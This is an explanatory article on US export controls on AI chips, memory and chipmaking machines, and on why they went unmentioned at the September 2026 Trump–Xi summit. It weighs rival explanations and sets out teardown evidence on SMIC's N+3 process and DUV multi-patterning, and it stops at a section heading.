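# Chinese chip self-reliance and the absence of export controls from the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

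## US chip export controls and how an AI chip is made

Since October 2022 the United States has required anyone supplying China with the most capable computer chips, or the machines that make them, to get a licence, which it often refuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls, and has since extended them to specialised memory and to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls mainly target AI chips, which are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's AI chips. The best-known Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

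When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September 2026, his summit with Donald Trump brought no movement on these controls. Analysts cited in the Korea Times said Beijing pressed less because it had grown more confident in its own capacity to make chips. China has long pursued self-reliance, which means replacing foreign technology with domestic products even when these are worse for now, and on their account this policy has begun to help China in negotiations. Whether they are right depends partly on engineering, because a country can be strong at one step of making an AI chip and nearly absent at another.

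### From design to server

Nvidia's H200, on sale since 2024, is a useful example because it is central to current US policy. Nvidia's engineers first design the chip, arranging some 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Their design software comes mostly from Siemens and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory. Many Chinese companies, including Huawei, also design AI chips, but the steps after design are harder.

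TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses the design to manufacture the chip. It makes the great majority of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States make far fewer. The raw material is the wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, which spends roughly three months in the factory. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away part of the film and repeat the process for the next layer, over hundreds of steps in total. Most of those machines come from five suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. China's closest equivalent to TSMC is SMIC, in Shanghai.

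The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology with a size, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The labels once referred to a dimension of the transistor in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but now a smaller number just means denser and more efficient circuits. TSMC makes the H200 with a version of its 5 nm technology.

Lithography, the printing of circuits with light, is the main limit on which generation of chips a factory can make. The shorter the light's wavelength, the finer the lines it can print. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one pass. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export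 licence since 2019. ASML also leads in advanced DUV machines, with Nikon of Japan a distant second.

A factory without EUV machines can still print finer detail using multi-patterning. It prints one layer in several passes, each slightly offset so that its lines fall between those of the pass before. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way. The extra passes take more machine time on every wafer and create more chances for a small misalignment or a speck of dust to ruin a chip.

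That damage lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large AI chips and costs $10,000 to process (round numbers for illustration), a yield of 80 per cent gives the factory 48 working chips at about $208 each. At 30 per cent it gets 18, at about $556 each, and needs nearly three wafers to match the output of one wafer at 80 per cent. So a working 5 nm chip from a Chinese factory would prove that the factory has a 5 nm process, but not how many such chips it can make or at what cost.

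The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because with ordinary memory chips it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Each HBM stack contains eight or more thin memory chips, connected by wiring that runs vertically through the silicon, and sits right beside the processor. The H200 has six stacks, which together deliver 4,800 gigabytes a second. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the HBM market, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to enter it.

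Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a finely wired base, which takes more precision than ordinary chip assembly. TSMC also does most of this work for Nvidia. Taiwanese server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the chips on boards, typically eight H200s to a server. They also add the networking and cooling that let thousands of chips work together in a data centre.

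### What the controls cover

Much of that chain lies outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security reaches it through foreign direct product rules, under which a good made abroad can fall under US law if its maker used American technology, software or tools. The Bureau greatly extended that reach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), reasoning that American tools are so common in chip factories that any chip can be presumed to have passed through at least one. A chipmaking machine built in a third country can therefore come under the US rules because of a single chip inside it. The 2024 rule largely exempts suppliers in countries that run comparable controls of their own. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that the exemptions were meant to reward countries such as Japan and the Netherlands.

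For finished chips, the test is a score called total processing performance. It equals the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that manages 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and it catches small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The entry for AI chips on the US control list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set it out, has two bands:

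| Band | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence to send chips in either band to China, although they can use an exception for some chips in the lower band. The entry does not cover chips that score below 4,800 and are not meant for data centres, such as those in most gaming computers. The 2026 rules build on this entry and changed who may receive the listed chips and on what terms.

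According to Nvidia, the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832, more than three times the upper threshold. Until January 2026, applications to ship it to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The H200 is below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

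A Chinese company could try to get round these controls by designing its own AI chip and having a foreign factory make it. The 2025 text therefore requires the factory to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14 nm generation or finer is a controlled AI chip. There are exceptions if an approved or authorised designer attests to the specifications, or if the chip stays under a transistor limit and is packaged either outside China or at an approved firm. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, well under half the H200's count. In November 2026 the Bureau narrowed these exceptions for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

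High-bandwidth memory has its own threshold, and any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence. An HBM3-generation stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second from a footprint of little more than a square centimetre, which is more than three times the threshold. The memory control does not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese buyer with a licence for an H200 gets its memory too, but a Chinese chipmaker cannot freely buy the same stacks for its own processors. Access to this memory is a separate obstacle from lithography for Chinese producers, and progress on one does not help with the other.

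The United States controls exports of chipmaking machines to China because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may make them instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security described domestic production as another way for China to get the same computing power. Some types of machine need a licence for any destination in China, while for others the requirement depends on which factory will receive them and what it makes. This leaves gaps, because an older factory may be able to buy the same machine that an advanced one cannot. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee in November 2025, McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that only country-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production would reliably work, and called for closing the gaps between American and allied rules.

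Servicing chipmaking machines matters nearly as much as selling them, because they need regular maintenance and spare parts, often from the manufacturer's own engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for "U.S. persons" who support the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and companies, so the requirement can stop an American engineer from working in an advanced Chinese factory even when the machine there came from outside the United States.

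Other restrictions depend on the buyer. The Entity List names companies to which US goods can be sold only with a licence, even if the goods are not otherwise restricted. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, and CSIS counted 140 additions in December 2024. The Bureau gave some listed firms a marking known as footnote 5, which extends the licence requirement to foreign-made chipmaking equipment and parts. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended that extension in November under the trade truce the two governments had reached in Busan.

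The last category is computing rented from abroad. A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary already needed a licence to receive AI chips, because the requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) spelled out in May. But the company could rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent out computing to Chinese companies on a large scale. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H200s.

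### The controls by date

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau introduced controls on AI chips, on computers that contain them and on machines for making advanced chips, together with the restriction on US persons.
- 25 October 2023: With the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau replaced the original chip criteria with the two bands above. The first version had also counted the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and Nvidia had sold China versions with slower links. A companion rule added more machines.
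- 2 December 2024: High-bandwidth memory came under control, along with more machines and more foreign-made equipment.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and the duties on chip factories. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the worldwide system.
- April 2025: Washington required licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China to sit just below the thresholds. It relented in July.
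- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. The Bureau's rule followed on 15 January 2026.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on rented computing took effect. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies there. In early December it was in force and open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

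The US has mostly tightened its rules, with the H20 and H200 as the exceptions. In 2026, Washington was thus offering China better finished chips while still restricting the memory and machines China would need to make its own.

### Four claims in one explanation

The idea that Beijing pressed less because of its own chips combines four claims. Each needs its own evidence, and any of them could be false even if the ones before it are true.

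Company records, production estimates and chip teardowns can partly answer whether Chinese chipmaking capacity has grown. The answer may differ by production step. For example, SMIC could master a new process generation while a shortage of memory still kept Chinese AI chips scarce.

It is unclear whether Beijing believes that this capacity suffices. Growth in output does not show what officials think of it. Their conduct, such as whether they let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips when Washington permits the sale, is better evidence but hard to interpret. A government committed to self-reliance might turn away foreign chips that its companies badly want, to guarantee customers for domestic ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so a restatement of that goal in 2026 is weak evidence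 of new confidence.

Evidence from the negotiations is needed to show whether confidence about chips led Beijing to press less on export controls at the summit. Chinese officials might have been confident but kept quiet for another reason, perhaps because they expected a refusal or cared more about tariffs or Taiwan. They might also have pressed in private.

**US bargaining leverage has therefore fallen.** Bargaining leverage is what Beijing would concede to have a control lifted or a threatened one withheld. It is separate from the denial effect, which is how far a control holds back Chinese computing. If Beijing has decided to live with fewer and slower chips while its own industry catches up, it may offer nothing for the removal of a control that still greatly hampers Chinese AI companies.

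## What was said about chips at the summits, and how analysts explained it

Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes at the White House on 24 September 2026, according to *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. Very little of what they said is public. The White House did not release a summary immediately after the meeting. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about policy, Trump told them that Xi "loves good granite" and that it had been a great meeting. Danny Russel, a State Department official under Barack Obama, observed that the leaders had spent more time on ceremonies and social events than on formal talks.

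Most of the detail therefore comes from Xinhua, China's official news agency. The South Korean agency Yonhap relayed Xinhua's account in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Xi welcomed a new trade arrangement, hoped that the United States would oppose Taiwan independence, and proposed more dialogue on artificial intelligence. The two men also discussed the Korean Peninsula, the Middle East and the war between Russia and Ukraine. Yonhap's list of topics does not include chips.

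Two of Xi's remarks that day might allude to export controls. On AI, he said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. At the welcome ceremony, he said he hoped Chinese companies would get fair treatment in the United States, as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump-Xi summit begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026). Either remark could refer to export controls, but could equally refer to limits on Chinese investment. Trump said in his welcoming remarks that the visit would cover "security, technology, and 'super intelligence'", his name for AI. Technology was therefore on the agenda, but these remarks don't show whether either side raised chips.

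The results were small. After talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the day before that the trade truce would be extended by two months, to 10 January 2027. Both sides said they had reached consensus on lowering tariffs on $60 billion of non-sensitive goods, but gave no timetable. AsiaOne's *Trump and Xi's 'stalemate' summit was a glitzy gift to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists some of the proposed cuts, with China's covering farm goods from corn to dairy and the United States' covering toys, fireworks and Christmas ornaments. The governments also launched an official dialogue on AI. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) includes technology competition and Taiwan among the questions the meeting left unresolved.

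The most direct statement about chips comes from Singapore's Straits Times. In *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, Kok and Lim (2026) wrote that the United States had not raised the prospect of easing semiconductor export controls, which they called "another sore point for Beijing". This statement covers what Washington did, but not whether Xi asked for anything.

### What Beijing wanted and what it asked for

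AP reported on the morning of the summit that Xi wanted Trump to end arms sales to Taiwan permanently and to loosen export restrictions on advanced chips. The Korea Times ran the story as *Trump, Xi head into Washington summit* (2026) and added in its summary that the leaders were likely to discuss both demands. AP kept the sentence about chips in the version it published after the meeting.

The strength of this evidence is debatable, because AP presented Xi's wish as background without attributing it to anyone. It probably reflects the agency's general understanding of Chinese policy rather than leaked talking points. But it is consistent with the Straits Times's reference to a "sore point", and together the two reports suggest that Beijing still minded the controls.

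They count less against the narrower idea that Beijing had stopped pushing. A government can want something and still choose not to spend much effort or money on getting it, and the explanation being tested is about effort. "Pressed less" could mean less than at earlier summits, less than on other subjects, or less than one would expect of a country whose companies are short of chips. The September record supports the second reading fairly well, since Xinhua reported what Xi wanted on Taiwan and Yonhap's summary has nothing comparable on chips. By itself, the record isn't evidence for or against the other two.

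Beijing did push on one US export control, though indirectly. The trade truce suspends Washington's Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to part-owned companies, in exchange for China suspending the rare-earth controls it announced on 9 October 2025. ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) called it an "export-control truce" for that reason. According to AP's preview in The Korea Times, the Chinese side had indicated it wanted the truce to last until Trump's term ends in January 2029, while US officials had suggested three to six months. Beijing was thus seeking about 26 more months of relief from the Affiliates Rule, along with lower tariffs, and got two months. A claim that China has lost interest in export controls is therefore hard to support unless it is limited to the controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

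### The Beijing summit in May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May is better documented. The White House issued a fact sheet on 17 May, which China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* summarised. China agreed to buy American farm products and Boeing jets and to let American beef and poultry back into its market. The governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade, for commerce in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* noted that the fact sheet included American concerns about rare earth supplies and that neither side had announced new export controls. The summit produced no equivalent passage about China's chip supplies.

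Accounts differ slightly on whether chip export controls came up. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed them at all, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* for the technology site The Next Web. The consultancy Sinolytics wrote in *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* that the issue had surfaced during the visit but had not become a central topic. It counted the lack of a clear roadmap on export controls among the most striking absences from the official communications.

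Both accounts can be right. The United States had by then cleared a group of Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had taken delivery, so somebody could have brought up the stalled sales without discussing which chips need a licence. Greer also had a reason to make his denial firm, because members of Congress who favour strict controls would have objected to any sign that Trump had bargained over them. His denial is still better evidence than anything available for September, when no American official gave a comparable account.

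Specialists who looked back on the May visit thought little had happened on technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the visit "almost unfruitful" on what she described as the core battlefield of science and technology.

The self-reliance explanation was already in print by 20 May, when the regulatory news service MLex published *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). MLex wrote that chip controls had been "notably absent" from the summit and attributed this partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency to secure relief from US curbs" as China sped up its push for technological self-sufficiency.

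MLex wrote "in part", which leaves room for other causes. It also referred to a push for self-sufficiency, which a country can make while still far from achieving it. The September explanation adds a stronger claim, that Chinese factories have made enough progress to give officials confidence, and production figures could refute it.

The September version of the explanation, which credits analysts in The Korea Times, is hard to trace to a named person or a detailed argument. The Reuters preview in The Korea Times cited analysts for the more modest claim that major breakthroughs were unlikely and that the tangible results might be limited to a longer truce and an agreement to examine threats from AI. The MLex version is therefore the one worth testing. Its date also matters, because whatever kept chips out of the September talks had apparently kept them out in May, so a development from the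 summer of 2026, such as a new Huawei chip or a jump in Chinese output, cannot be the whole cause.

Analysts in September described a confident Beijing, but they mostly attributed that confidence to factors other than chips. Edgard Kagan, who handled East Asia policy under Trump and Joe Biden, told AP that Xi "very much believes the U.S. is in hurtling decline". The Reuters report in AsiaOne cited rare earths as a powerful source of Chinese leverage and noted that China's trade with the world had surged despite Trump's tariffs. If Xi felt strong at the White House, these reasons would hold even if Huawei could not make competitive AI chips.

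### What silence can show

The public record is consistent with several different conversations. Xi might never have mentioned chips. He might have raised them and been refused, and neither side wanted to publicise it. Or Bessent and He Lifeng might have agreed beforehand not to discuss chips, in which case nobody outside the two teams knows who made that decision.

Xinhua reported Xi's wish that the United States oppose Taiwan independence, although Washington had given no sign of changing its position, so Chinese officials do not hide every request that fails. If Xi had made an equally forceful demand about chips, Xinhua could have reported that too. This is only weak evidence that he made no such demand, because pressing the United States on Taiwan shows resolve to a domestic audience, while asking for American chips would conflict with the policy of telling Chinese companies to do without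 them. A Chinese leader who badly wanted relief from the export controls would therefore have good reason to seek it in private.

Before he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said he would discuss Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips. Policy Magazine's *Parsing the Takeaways from the Trump-Xi Bilateral* reports that he did not bring them up, so the choice not to discuss them was at least partly American. Counting that meeting, the leaders passed over important chip questions three times within a year, while China's capacity was presumably changing. If the silence was much the same each time, it is a poor measure of that change.

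How strongly the silence on chips supports the self-reliance explanation depends on what Chinese officials would have done if they were worried about their chip supply. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer thinks before the summit that officials are equally likely to be confident or worried, and that confident officials would keep chips out of the public record nine times in ten. If worried officials would do so seven times in ten, the silence raises the chance that officials are confident from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. If worried officials would do so only one time in ten, it raises the chance to 90 per cent. The case for the self-reliance explanation therefore depends on worried officials rarely keeping chips out of the public record, but the reasons for discretion just given suggest they would often do so.

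We also can't infer much about new controls from the silence about easing old ones. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that in November China's foreign ministry condemned the American rule on rented computing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

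In September, the two governments announced no change to the chip controls, and neither made such a change a public condition for anything else. Beijing accepted a short truce and a modest tariff deal without visibly holding out for looser controls. That is consistent with Beijing placing little value on looser controls, but also with it believing that Washington would not agree to them.

### The rival explanations

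MLex's explanation depends on Chinese officials believing that their factories make enough AI chips, or soon will. Relief from US controls would then be worth less to Beijing, and it would make sense to use the meeting for something else. The explanation could hold even if the officials were wrong, because they could overestimate their chipmakers and negotiate accordingly for a year or two before they noticed shortages.

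People also use "self-reliance" to mean keeping the home market for Chinese chips. This motive differs in how good officials think those chips are, since they might keep Nvidia out because Chinese chips would lose in open competition. When a Chinese AI company buys from Nvidia, Huawei or another Chinese designer loses an order. Those designers need orders to pay for further development, and they need customers whose engineers will put up with unfamiliar software and report what goes wrong. This reading fits Sinolytics' report that Chinese buyers paused H200 orders on guidance from Beijing, and Stan's report that Chinese customs was still blocking licensed H200s in September. Neither fact shows why Xi kept quiet in Washington, but both make it less surprising that he would not ask for more of the chips his own officials were turning away.

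Protecting domestic chipmakers explains a lack of interest in finished chips. But a government building up its own chipmakers should still be eager for foreign chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, since the chipmakers would use them, and a confident government should want them too, if less urgently. The silence about those must have another explanation.

Export controls may have been absent from the summit because China saw no use in asking for their removal, though it wanted them gone as much as ever. Kok and Lim cited analysts who thought China understood how few concessions it could get while Congress was pressing for a tougher line. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, told them that China did not expect drastic changes and wanted to stabilise the relationship first. Hoo Tiang Boon of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said China's strategy was to get through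 Trump's term as unscathed as possible. Hoo noted that American restrictions had kept coming after the friendly summit in May, including a July ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots.

One objection is that asking Trump to loosen controls might have worked. A realist in Beijing would have noticed that he had already relented on the H20 and approved the H200, both despite opposition from people in Washington who favoured strict controls. The objection is weaker for chipmaking machines and memory, where Trump had made no comparable concession.

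Xi also had other things to ask for, and chips could have mattered a good deal to him while ranking below them. Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, and Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Reuters that frequent meetings between the leaders gave Beijing more time on such sales. Rush Doshi, a China specialist quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations after the May summit, thought Xi wanted to "lock in a 'truce'" on favourable terms and make it last beyond Trump's presidency.

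Beijing may also have considered what it would have to give up for a concession. Huang Chin-Hao of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore expected Washington to want better access to rare earths in return for lowering barriers in particular sectors or making the tariff truce more permanent. If Washington wanted the same for easing chip controls, Beijing would have to give up part of its best source of leverage, which it might prefer to save for Taiwan or tariffs. This is close to saying that the US has little bargaining leverage over chips, but the reason would be the value of rare earths to Beijing rather than better Chinese chips.

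Another possible explanation is that US rules already gave Chinese companies some access to advanced chips. By September, they could in principle get H200s under licence, and they could rent time on better chips in other countries' data centres, a practice Washington did not restrict until November. If Chinese officials thought this was enough for the moment, they might have seen little reason to raise export controls again, particularly if doing so drew attention to the rented computing. The H200 part of this argument is weak while Chinese customs blocks the deliveries. The rental part is stronger, but it awkwardly implies that Beijing could stay quiet because its companies were still using American chips.

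Finally, the presidents may have left chips to their officials. *Five key takeaways* suggests that the truce extension pushed technology restrictions into the next round of talks, along with tariffs, Chinese purchases and rare earths. Huang also expected officials to do the more consequential bargaining over trade barriers after the summit. It is unclear which officials would handle chips. The new Board of Trade covers non-sensitive goods, which presumably excludes chips, so the channel between Bessent and He is more likely.

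These explanations lead to different expectations about what Beijing does when Washington changes its offer:

| Explanation | Washington permits more finished chips | Washington offers machines or memory | Washington tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in domestic supply | Companies buy few, and officials need not stop them | Mild interest, at a low price | A protest for form's sake |
| Protecting the home market | Companies want them and officials block or ration them | Strong interest in whatever Chinese firms cannot make | Anger mainly over machines and memory |
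| Realism about Congress | Beijing accepts, since it need not ask | Beijing accepts, and might pay | A real protest, with little hope of reversal |
| Taiwan and tariffs come first | Beijing accepts if the price is low | The same | A response that spares the truce |
| Enough access already | Companies buy steadily | Interest continues | A sharp protest if the access itself goes |
| Talks at a lower level | Terms emerge from talks between ministers | The same | Complaints go through the same channel |

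More than one of these explanations may well be right. Beijing could be blocking H200s to help Huawei and also keeping quiet about lithography because it expects a refusal. The phrase "Beijing pressed less" also obscures possible differences among officials. Those responsible for industry might care most about Chinese chipmakers' orders, while those who manage relations with Washington might care most about the truce.

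The table's confidence and protection explanations both imply few H200s in Chinese data centres, so low sales don't show which is right. The two differ on whether officials had to stop companies from buying. If Alibaba or ByteDance placed large orders and then withdrew them on official instructions, the companies evidently did not share whatever confidence the officials had. Retaliation that also harms China is a better sign of how much a control hurts than protests are, because governments routinely condemn new restrictions.

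Beijing's response to an offer of EUV machines, which Washington has not made in public, would be more informative than any of these. If the United States and the Netherlands allowed China to buy the machines, Beijing would have little reason to refuse in order to protect its home market, since no Chinese company sells one. A government confident in its own chipmakers would concede little in return. If Beijing were willing to concede a lot, for instance by guaranteeing rare-earth supplies, its silence in September would more likely have come from expecting no such offer than from confidence in its chipmakers.

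## Teardowns and company records: what Chinese factories can make

SMIC has published no roadmap for its most advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying Huawei phones and cutting up the chips inside. TechInsights, a Canadian company, has taken chips apart for decades, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis recently built its own laboratory in Oregon. Their measurements are the best evidence on whether Chinese chipmaking has advanced. Teardowns don't show the scale or cost of production, but SMIC's accounts and the sales of foreign chipmaking-equipment companies give some idea of both.

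### How a teardown identifies a process

In a teardown, a laboratory takes a chip out of its package, photographs it to record its size and layout, and cuts slices thin enough for an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's teardown of the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 phones that Huawei launched in late 2025.

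Two measurements largely determine how many transistors fit on a chip. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate, the part of a transistor that switches it on and off, to the next. Cell height is the height of the standard blocks that designers lay out in rows to build a circuit. A factory tunes its whole production line to these dimensions, so they identify a process much better than a label like "5 nm". SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a gate pitch of about 63 nanometres and a cell height of 252. SemiAnalysis found a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 228 in the Kirin 9030. Each is about 9.5 per cent smaller, so a block of the same design takes up 0.905 × 0.905, or 82 per cent, of its former area.

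As a rough check, the photographs show that one type of processor core is about 22 per cent smaller in the Kirin 9030 than in the Kirin 9020, which was made on N+2, although the core's design hardly changed. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of the reduction to the new process and the rest to a tighter layout.

For comparison, SemiAnalysis cut up a cheap phone chip that TSMC had made on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. Its gate pitch was the same as SMIC's, at 57 nanometres, but its cells were taller, at 240 nanometres, so SMIC's process fits about 5 per cent more cells into the same area. That accounts for the difference in transistor density. Ahmad and Wagner put the density at 113.4 million per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC.

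Six months earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had concluded from the Kirin 9030's dimensions that SMIC made the chip with a new process, N+3, which was still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Until then, observers had been guessing that it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or a product of improved N+2.

### SMIC's process generations

In 2022, TechInsights found SMIC's first known 7 nm-class chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine (*SMIC’s Next Generation Process*). The discovery left open whether SMIC could make something as complicated as a phone processor. Huawei had lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and was buying its phone processors from the American company Qualcomm. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000s, made on SMIC's N+2 process, which SemiAnalysis judged to be a true 7 nm process by density. Huawei used N+2 for two more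 generations of phone chips before N+3 arrived.

| Process | First Huawei phone chip | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Similar in density to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 2023 | 63 | 252 | about 93 | TSMC's 7 nm of 2018 |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 57 | 228 | 113 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (projected) | – | 54 | 198 | 138 | TSMC's 5 nm |
| N+5 (projected) | – | 53 | 170 | 164 | Intel 18A, high-performance version |

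The N+2 density follows from the process's dimensions. The last two rows are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could do next without EUV.

SMIC therefore made a real advance between 2023 and 2025, but from a low starting point. The flagship phone chip that TSMC made for Huawei in 2020 used a denser process than the chip Huawei launched in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process is about half as dense as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and expects a gap of that size to last until 2030 as SMIC and TSMC both improve.

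The two laboratories differ slightly on where the advance came from. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors themselves. Ahmad and Wagner measured a useful reduction in gate pitch and a larger one, 19 per cent, in the spacing of the finest wires. Those wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than in Intel's newest laptop chips. SMIC has still not overtaken Intel, though some headlines suggested it had. Intel's process packs in more transistors overall and uses them more efficiently, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

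### Printing fine detail with DUV machines

In one pass, the best DUV machines can print lines about 76 nanometres apart, measured from one line to the next, and SMIC needs some of them 32 nanometres apart. Offset passes have to line up almost perfectly, so for its tightest layers SMIC appears to use a kind of multi-patterning in which the first pattern guides the later ones. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed it for the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

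1. The DUV machine prints a pattern of lines 128 nanometres apart, which is easy for it.
2. Another machine coats the lines with a thin, even film. A third etches the film away from every flat surface, leaving it only on the sides of the lines.
3. A further step removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls behind, so the spacing is now 64 nanometres.
4. The factory repeats the coating, etching and removal using these walls as the starting lines, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.
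5. The DUV machine prints more patterns to mark the parts of the walls that the circuit doesn't need, and the factory removes those parts before etching the design into the silicon.

The finest wires apparently need the same fourfold method. The next two layers of wiring, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only one doubling. TSMC's N6 can use doubling throughout because its tightest wires are about 40 nanometres apart.

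Every doubling adds the cost of more coating, etching and cleaning, and errors in one round carry into the next. If the film in step 2 is a nanometre too thick, the gaps come out alternately wide and narrow. The widths of SMIC's finest wires alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as a sign of quadruple patterning. The patterns in step 5 must also align with lines 32 nanometres apart, and an error of a few nanometres can cut the wrong line.

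Small losses add up over a long process. In a hypothetical example, if each additional step ruined half a per cent of the chips that would otherwise have worked, forty such steps would leave 82 per cent of them (0.995⁴⁰).

A finished chip contains no direct evidence of the wavelength of light used to print it, and Ahmad and Wagner say they can tell double from quadruple patterning but not DUV from EUV. SMIC's use of DUV is therefore an inference, but a safe one, because a factory with an EUV machine would have little reason to use such a laborious process.

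SMIC can continue down this path, but it will become increasingly difficult. To reach N+4, it would probably have to move at least one more wiring layer from double to quadruple patterning and fit the transistors into shorter cells. For N+5, it would probably have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning new features with those on the front. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but they expect the combination to take longer and leave less margin for error than the move to N+3 did.

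### A phone chip made of two dies

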